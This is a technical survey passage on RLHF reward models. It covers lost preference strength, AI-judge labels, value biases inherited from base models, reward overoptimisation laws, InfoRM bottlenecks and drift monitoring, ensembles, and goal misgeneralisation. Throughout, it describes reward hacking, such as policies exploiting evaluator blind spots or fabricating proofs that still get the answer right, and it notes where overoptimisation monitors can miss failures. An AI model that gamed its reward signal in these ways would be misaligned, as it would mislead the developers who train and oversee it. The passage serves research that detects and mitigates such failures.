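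The proof constructs a population whose labels don't reveal the best answer. For example, with s = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special answer then wins half its comparisons against each of the others, and the others split evenly among themselves, so no method can find the special answer except by luck, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

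Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a constraint keeping the policy near its reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about s for large s, twice the unavoidable amount. With a cap on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. The example behind the exponential result has three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which is popular but which the reference model hardly ever writes, so the capped policy has to choose between a and b. Most users mildly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority strongly prefers b. Raters seldom compare a with b directly, so both scores depend on comparisons with c, where b's few supporters give it a slight edge over a. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, and the policy produces b, which most users like less.

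This construction needs a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model writes. It is an open question whether the damage can be as severe without that mismatch, but the example is still a good reason to collect comparisons among answers the policy is likely to produce.

Another remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the win rates directly instead of fitting one score per answer. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the unavoidable limit, with or without a cap on KL divergence and however developers choose the pairs. But it doesn't recover the missing preference strengths, so in the 60/40 example it would also choose A, which wins 53% of the time. All these results concern worst cases, so they do not show how much utility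 real users lose.

### Labels written by an AI judge

Replacing human raters with an AI judge adds a step. The judge's standard for a good answer comes from its own training, so the reward model compresses another model's approximation of what people value, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. A judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time also removes the disagreement among raters, which carried some information about strength of preference. In the 60/40 example, it would pick the same answer, either A or B, almost every time, instead of picking A 53% of the time.

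*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with human raters on 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model marked whether each final answer was helpful and whether it was harmless. In 73% of pairs, these marks favoured neither answer, though a human had picked one.

In the remaining pairs, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the humans more often when a separate reward model also did. The team scored the pairs with two versions of this reward model, one from before it trained on the dataset and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Two independently trained models therefore tended to disagree with the human labels on the same pairs, so a developer who used one to check the other would miss many of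 those disagreements.

The humans may still have been wrong. When the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the answers apart, and a label on such a pair may be little better than chance. Wen and colleagues found that a model's own labels beat crowdsourced ones, which also suggests that AI labels can be better for widely shared concepts.

Judges differ in their biases, however. Revel and colleagues had two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, mark the same features on a 1% sample. Their marks for harmlessness largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but in some cases their marks for tone and eloquence did not correlate with its marks. A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 94% on the safety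 questions in one benchmark for judges but 57% on questions about following precise instructions. Developers who use AI labels should therefore check them against human labels separately for each kind of question.

### How the base model fills the gaps

A reward model has to score answers unlike any the raters saw. Many scoring rules fit the same labels but score these answers differently. Since a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, the language model's existing tendencies influence which rule it learns.

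Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these leanings with exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They used word lists from psychology to see which values ranked highest. One list covers agency (individual achievement), with words such as "success" and "skills", and another covers communion (relationships with others), with words such as "love" and "friends".

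The team tested ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, with 54 versions of the prompt. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. The effect was medium-sized. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based ones.

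The same difference appeared in the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively more probability than Gemma 2 2B did, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. The researchers also treated the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward, as in DPO, and weighted it by each token's average probability so that tokens very unlikely under both models could not dominate. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the implied reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

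To find out how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from the two base models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs on a larger dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared at around 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another team had trained a Llama–Gemma pair on more than 630,000 preferences, and it also showed a striking gap. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

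One-word answers are unlike most of the answers in preference datasets, so these tests examine the reward model where the labels constrain it least. They show what determines its scores when the labels don't, but they are weaker evidence about how it scores ordinary answers. Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a mistake, but the practical concern is that no rater chose between them. Pretrained weights can restore information the labels lost, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but they can also supply preferences that differ between companies' base models.

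### Surface features

Reward models may also rely on features that happened to accompany good answers in the training data. Length is the usual example. If better answers tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many labels by favouring long ones. Revel and colleagues examined other such features, including eloquence and positive tone. They used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to an answer's score with the others held constant. The reward model had 435 million parameters, and after training its scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

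| Feature of the answer | Points before training on the dataset | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive tone (per step) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training had the intended effect on harmlessness and helpfulness, and it reduced the bonus for eloquence. But the remaining bonus of 0.81 points would still let an eloquent answer beat an otherwise equal one 69% of the time under Bradley–Terry. The slight penalty for honesty would be a problem for an assistant that should admit when it is unsure. The evidence for this penalty is weak, though, because GPT-4 Turbo judged about 95% of the answers honest and its judgements may be wrong.

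After training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, its ranking had matched the human's before training but no longer did. These figures overstate the loss, because some labels were arbitrary choices between near-identical answers, and a reward model that matched every label would have learned those too.

A regression cannot show that eloquence itself raises the reward, because eloquent answers may be better in ways that GPT-4 Turbo did not mark. The researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by little more than a tenth, which was statistically significant. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, so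 part of the apparent bonus for eloquence may really be a reward for quality.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis gives a single account of how such weaknesses lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people wanted. Let z stand for everything that matters about an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The true objective is r* = f(z), but the evaluator computes e = C(z), where C is a compression that gives some very different answers the same score. According to the hypothesis, compression creates blind spots, optimisation pushes the policy into them because high scores are easier to get there, and the policy and evaluator adapt to each other in ways that make the blind spots permanent.

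Even an error-free program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same reward to a valid proof and a fabricated one with the same answer. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, the reward does nothing to favour the valid one. Because different answers can share a score, replacing human labels with AI judges or automatic checks changes which failures appear without removing them all.

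"Compression" is a less useful name for the other failures it covers. Harm arises when the evaluator gives the same score to answers that the true objective r* would separate, or ranks them in the wrong order. Reducing an answer to one number cannot be the fault, because r* is itself a single number that combines many features. A bonus for eloquence can put answers in the wrong order without compressing anything, and calling that compression only restates that the proxy is imperfect. The third force is absent from the simplest form of RLHF, where the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

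The hypothesis also provides no way to measure C, so it cannot predict which blind spot a policy will find or how much hacking to expect. A fair test would hold the amount of optimisation fixed, vary how much information the evaluator preserves, and check whether hacking falls as it preserves more. Taken literally, the hypothesis fits poorly with the evidence on information-bottleneck reward models, which compress answers more than usual and appear to suffer less hacking. Hacking seems to depend more on which information an evaluator discards than on how much it discards.

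### Asking for more than a winner

The most direct way to recover preference strength is to ask raters how much better one answer is. In the 60/40 example, they could mark an answer as slightly better, worth 1 point, or much better, worth 3. If the 60% marked A as slightly better and the 40% marked B as much better, A's average score would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which correctly favours B. This relies on raters using the scale in roughly the same way, and anyone who calls every preference strong gets extra influence.

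Raters can also give reasons, which many have already worked out in order to choose. Hong and colleagues trained AI judges on a dataset in which people had explained each preference in a sentence or two. The usual reinforcement learning method ignores these explanations because it rewards a judge only for picking the right winner. Hong and colleagues instead used the same model as teacher and student, as in the method Zhang and colleagues studied, and gave only the teacher the human explanation. The student writes an assessment of the two answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

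The explanations mainly affected which standards the judge applied. The passages that named and defined its criteria made up 17% of the tokens but accounted for 44% of the total divergence between student and teacher. The researchers got their best results by training only on the 30% of tokens where the explanation most widened the teacher's range of likely words. They suspected that training on tokens where it narrowed the range would make the judge memorise particular phrases.

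With a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 74.1% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 80.5% on chat questions, and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factual questions. On maths, where the standard is clear, there was no real difference on one benchmark and a fall from 87.4% to 84.2% on another. The overall gain at this size depended on selecting tokens, since training on every token gave an average of 80.2% across both benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for reinforcement learning and 82.5% with the selection.

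The researchers also had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. The pieces picked by the judge trained on explanations beat reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained only on winners. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided these comparisons with the reference answers, and the researchers did not train a policy against either judge, so the benefit for a finished assistant is still uncertain.

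### Keeping annotators distinguishable

Recording which rater gave each label takes little effort and makes more methods possible later. The limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for every method depends on each user supplying only one comparison. With two or more comparisons from the same person, a method could look for patterns in that person's choices and use them to find answers that a minority values highly. In the example with the special answer, it could identify a user who repeatedly chose that answer over different alternatives.

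Ordinary methods do not use rater identities. Even with several comparisons per user, the same limit applies to any method that avoids favouring an answer that loses head to head against every other answer, including RLHF and Nash learning. A developer would have to store the identities and fit a model that uses them, for instance by estimating separate utilities for each rater or group before averaging.

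A user who prefers B to A by 10 units would choose A about once in 22,000 tries, so repeating the question a hundred times could not distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 7. People may also remember and repeat their earlier answer. Comparisons with intermediate answers work better, because gaps add up under Bradley–Terry. If four other answers sit between A and B at intervals of 2 units, the user will pick the better of each neighbouring pair about 88% of the time, and a moderate number of comparisons can measure each step. This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that people who choose more consistently care more.

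### Choosing the base model

Christian and colleagues argue that choosing a base model is partly a choice of values. The Llama- and Gemma-based reward models they tested were all among the leaders on the standard benchmark, so a benchmark score would not reveal the difference in values. Developers can check for it by training reward models from two base models on the same labels and comparing their scores on prompts that matter. New labels would help most where the two disagree, because the existing labels have not determined the score there. More data of the same kind is a slower remedy, as the Qwen results show.

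This test cannot detect biases that both base models share. If both are biased towards confident answers, the reward models trained from them may agree with each other and still give the assistant a misleading training signal.

### Limiting what the reward model can use

A developer can also make it costly for the reward model to rely on irrelevant details. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, do this with an information bottleneck. Their reward model first converts each answer into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then computes the score from the code alone. If X is the pair of answers, S the codes and Y the label, the aim is to maximise

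I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y).

The first quantity is what the codes reveal about the label, and the second is what they reveal about the answers beyond the label. The constant λ sets the price of that extra information. Neither quantity is practical to compute directly, so training minimises this loss instead:

−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + λ · [KL(p(s | x, y⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | x, y⁻) ‖ N(0, I))].

The term with the logarithm is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that g computes each score from a code, s⁺ for the preferred answer and s⁻ for the rejected one. For each number in a code, the network outputs a mean and a variance and draws the number from the normal distribution they define, so the noise blurs any detail that the network does not encode strongly.

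Each of the two KL terms measures how far the distribution of one answer's code is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every answer and so carries no information about any of them. A number in the code with mean m and variance v adds ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) nats, which is zero if m = 0 and v = 1. Encoding a feature clearly, say with m = 2 and v = 0.1, adds 2.7 nats. The reward model therefore tends to keep a feature only if it improves the prediction of labels by more than λ times the KL it adds.

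These terms penalise all information in the code, including information that helps to predict the label, so too large a λ would remove useful features as well. The method can filter out accidental patterns, but it can't separate good reasons for a preference from the raters' own biases. If raters consistently favour confident answers, confidence helps to predict their labels and will pass through the bottleneck.

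To test InfoRM against a known objective, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the true objective. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset. They trained smaller reward models on each version and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. With a standard reward model, the gold reward eventually fell while the reward model's own score kept rising, especially with the flipped labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising on both versions.

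*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On held-out labels from the training datasets, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model. On unfamiliar benchmarks it was more accurate in every case, often by a small margin. InfoRM raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 40.6% to 46.9% with Llama 2 but only from 53.9% to 54.5% with Qwen2.5.

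They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table shows how often InfoRM's policy won and lost against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty; the other comparisons were ties. In the last column, InfoRM's policy was also trained with a penalty for answers whose codes were far from the codes of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost | Harmlessness with distance penalty: won / lost |
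|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

InfoRM did much better than the standard method on helpfulness with all four models. On harmlessness, the bottleneck alone did worse than the standard method with Qwen2.5 and slightly worse with Llama 3. This contradicts the paper's claim that it consistently does better. Adding the distance penalty reversed both results, so a bottleneck seems to work best alongside some limit on drift and to be a poor replacement for one.

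### A warning signal from the codes

The codes can also help to detect overoptimisation while the policy trains. The 2024 version of InfoRM grouped the policy's answers into clusters and measured how far these lay from the earlier model's answers, but the result had no natural threshold. In 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis outlier probability. They record the codes of answers written before reinforcement learning and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For each new answer with code s, the squared distance is

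d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Dividing by the covariance makes a given deviation count for more in directions where the earlier answers varied little. If the earlier codes follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has numbers. The method flags an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The signal is the share of answers it flags, so it should start near 1%.

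In the experiments, the signal stayed low early in training and rose sharply when the policy trained against the standard reward model began to deteriorate. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking also tended to lie far from the earlier ones. This pattern did not appear reliably in a standard reward model's internal representations. A developer therefore needs an InfoRM model to use the signal, but can use it to monitor a policy trained against any reward model.

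GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetitive or long-winded text, faults that can make an answer look unusual. A fluent, confident, false answer may look just like the earlier model's answers, so the measured distance from those answers could stay low while the assistant loses its ability to express doubt. The distance could also rise because the policy has learned something new and useful. Once a developer adds the distance penalty to the reward, training directly pushes the policy to keep its answers close to the earlier ones, so a low distance is no longer independent evidence that the answers are good.

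## Optimising a policy against the reward model

Once the reward model is fitted, training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest. Some of those answers are good and others score highly because of errors in the reward model, and stronger optimisation leads the policy to more of both.

The simplest way to optimise against the reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for the best of 100. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights, and usually moves the policy much further from the original.

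### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The first careful measurements of overoptimisation came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against them. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

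best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b shrinks as the reward model grows. For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The team fitted the formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

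Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If a score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score adds half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the labelled data, such as very long ones that the reward model still scores highly after extra length has stopped helping.

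Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

More preference data raised the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they found no clean formula for how much.

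### How much improvement the labels can support

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. It has these parts:

- Answer i has a gold reward Rᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.)
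- Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p.
- The dataset holds M comparisons between answers. Whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor which answers the prompt would make relevant.
- The base policy π₀ picks a relevant answer without any information about rewards, so its average gold reward is μ.
- The trained policy π may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from π₀ is at most K.
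- The gain Δ is the trained policy's average gold reward minus μ.

The theorem is

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, first by the KL budget and then by the data. The first half uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under π is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π₀. Let J be the answer the policy picks, let t be any positive number, and take f = t(R_J − μ). The base policy's choice is unrelated to the rewards, so under π₀ the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

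Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the second half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, whose expected reward stays at μ. So the gain is at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of Rᵢ − μ among the relevant answers that appear in the data, or zero if none is positive. Now e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over those answers, so its average is at most

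1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so the smaller one caps the gain. Neither bound assumes that the labels are correct, and the cap is the same for noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

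The table shows this calculation for p = 0.01. The last column gives the n at which best-of-n sampling reaches the KL divergence in the third column.

| Comparisons | Cap on the gain | KL divergence at which the data becomes the limit | Best-of-n equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 5.3 nats | about 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 nats | about 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | about 54,000 |

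Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the cap by only 14%. If a developer allows only 2 nats of KL divergence, the cap is 2σ with any of these datasets, so more comparisons would not raise it. With 100,000 comparisons, allowing more than 7.6 nats does not raise the cap either. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with ln(pM), or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data.

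The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The quantity p is a stylised measure of how much labels collected on some prompts help with others, and a tenfold error in it shifts the budget by the same 2.3 nats.

The best possible policy may also fall short of the cap. The paper shows how to come close by comparing every pair among √(2M) answers, then picking the highest-ranked relevant one from a random sample of up to about e^K. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain is at least about σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), which for fixed p ends up within a factor of √2 of the cap. But at p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the formula gives only 1.7σ, which it reaches at 1.5 nats. So the 7.6 nats in the table is a ceiling on the useful budget, and the best budget could be well below it.

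The bound does not predict the later decline either, since it becomes flat beyond the budget. In the team's construction, the proxy is the exact expected gold reward given the labels, so maximising it cannot lower the expected gold reward, however large K becomes. A decline requires a reward model that generalises incorrectly from its labels, for example by extending a preference for length too far.

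### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, arranged them in 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy at any strength of optimisation. Besides best-of-n, they tried reweighting the answers exponentially by score, as in the formula for the best policy.

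The table shows the R² of four growth formulas fitted to these peaks, which is the share of the variation that each formula explains. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold scorer's ranking.

| Proxy size, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
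| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(ln M) from ln M much less clearly, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With exact labels, the predicted form fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns.

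Each fit had two free constants, so the experiments tested how the peak grows with data, but not the height of the cap or the recommended KL budget. The gold rewards for individual prompts were somewhat skewed, which suggests the law does not depend on exactly normal rewards. The experiments did not include human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why accuracy is not enough

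Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks an honest hedge above a bluff, with scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and the reference model produces each half the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy hedges only 52.5% of the time, so it barely reflects the correct ranking.

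*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the average squared distance between the score of an answer written by the current policy and the mean score of such answers. The paper proves that when this variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small, so both the proxy and the gold reward rise slowly. As the variance shrinks, the training time needed grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong but gives a very high score to one good answer. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

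To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, after putting their scores on a common scale. One model was the gold scorer with its scores compressed, which left every ranking correct but cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on learned models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned model outperformed training on the gold reward.

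After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged the two. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately included squeezed model. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because the gold reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models and could then fall. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not show a matching increase.

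Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. A reward model that picks well among finished answers may therefore still train a policy slowly in reinforcement learning. Before training, a developer can sample answers from the policy and check both their rankings and the gaps between their scores. For the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, the sample has to include hedged answers. If the policy almost never hedges, the reward for hedging adds almost nothing to the reward variance.

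### Limiting drift and stopping early

The usual protection against overoptimisation is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence and only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward hacking still occurs under KL penalties, and proposes retraining the reward model to give the policy's answers low scores.

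A limit on KL divergence chosen for one optimisation method does not transfer to another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt for best-of-n, or 8.4 nats, while some of their reinforcement learning runs exceeded 150 nats. They estimated the two figures differently, but much of the gap is real. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, whereas reinforcement learning can also increase KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward. The 7.6 nats in the worked example would therefore be a poor stopping point for a reinforcement learning run.

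Early stopping works if the developer can tell when the policy's true quality peaks, which the proxy's score can't show. The developer has to evaluate the policy periodically during the run, using fresh human labels or a trusted scorer kept out of training. InfoRM's warning signal is a cheaper but less direct check.

### Scoring cautiously with several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five on the same labels, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

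- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement

Suppose four of the models score an answer at 2 and the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 7. A second answer gets 2.5 from all five. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 3 to 2.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty cuts the first answer's score to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5, so the second ranks higher under this method too.

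The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With 25% of the labels flipped, best-of-n sampling with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved a final gold reward about 75% higher than with single reward models. Among the rules for combining the ensemble's scores, only the mean still led to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

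Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward of an answer, the cautious score is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible values of r and β is the price of drift from the KL penalty. As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. Keeping only the first correction to the mean gives the variance rule, with λ = 1/(2β). In the example, β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and the full formula scores the first answer at 2.22. The variance rule's score of 1 is lower than any of the five models gave, so it can punish disagreement too severely when one score is far from the rest.

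Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Similarly, Miao and colleagues show that the distance penalty they use with InfoRM amounts to caution about directions where the earlier answers varied little.

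Like majority voting among labellers, these rules cannot correct an error that all the reward models share. Fein and colleagues found one such error, a bias against hedged answers, in all five models they tested. Shared errors are more likely when the models in an ensemble are trained on the same labels from the same pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

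### Distilling the reward model into the policy

Caution is harder to add to DPO, which has no separate score to adjust. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong without one. Most preference datasets label each pair once, which makes the preferred answer look certain to win. The DPO training loss then keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's grows, so it has no finite optimum. The ratio can grow even while both probabilities fall. For example, a policy that cuts the preferred answer from 10% to 0.1% and the rejected one from 10% to nearly zero lowers its loss, but most of its probability is then on answers that nobody labelled. The constant β can slow this process but cannot change the eventual result.

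Their remedy trains an ordinary reward model first and then copies its score gaps into the policy. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the policy minimises

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log (π(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x) / (π(y₂|x) π₀(y₁|x)))]².

The term with the logarithm is the reward gap implied by the policy's probabilities, as in DPO, and the method moves it towards the reward model's gap. If the reward model's gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the training loss reaches zero when the policy's odds of y₁ over y₂ are e² ≈ 7.4 times the reference model's. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so the pair now has a finite target. The answers need no human labels, and the developer can compute all the scores in advance. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently varied set of answers, the method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the KL penalty.

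The policy will also copy the reward model's mistakes. A cautious version therefore uses a family of reward models that all fit the labels reasonably well, and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. This is provably equivalent to adding another KL term to the training loss. In experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO when the preference data was unbiased and significantly better when it was biased. It is similar to using a teacher's probabilities as a reward, but here the teacher is a reward model that outputs only a score.

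### From the reward to a goal

Information can be lost even when the reward is perfect, because the policy is trained on particular prompts and then has to act on prompts it has never seen. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the rewards contain no information about which one the developers meant. The policy may then learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce this failure.

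*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration that a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The reward was correct in every training level, so a better reward model would not have helped.

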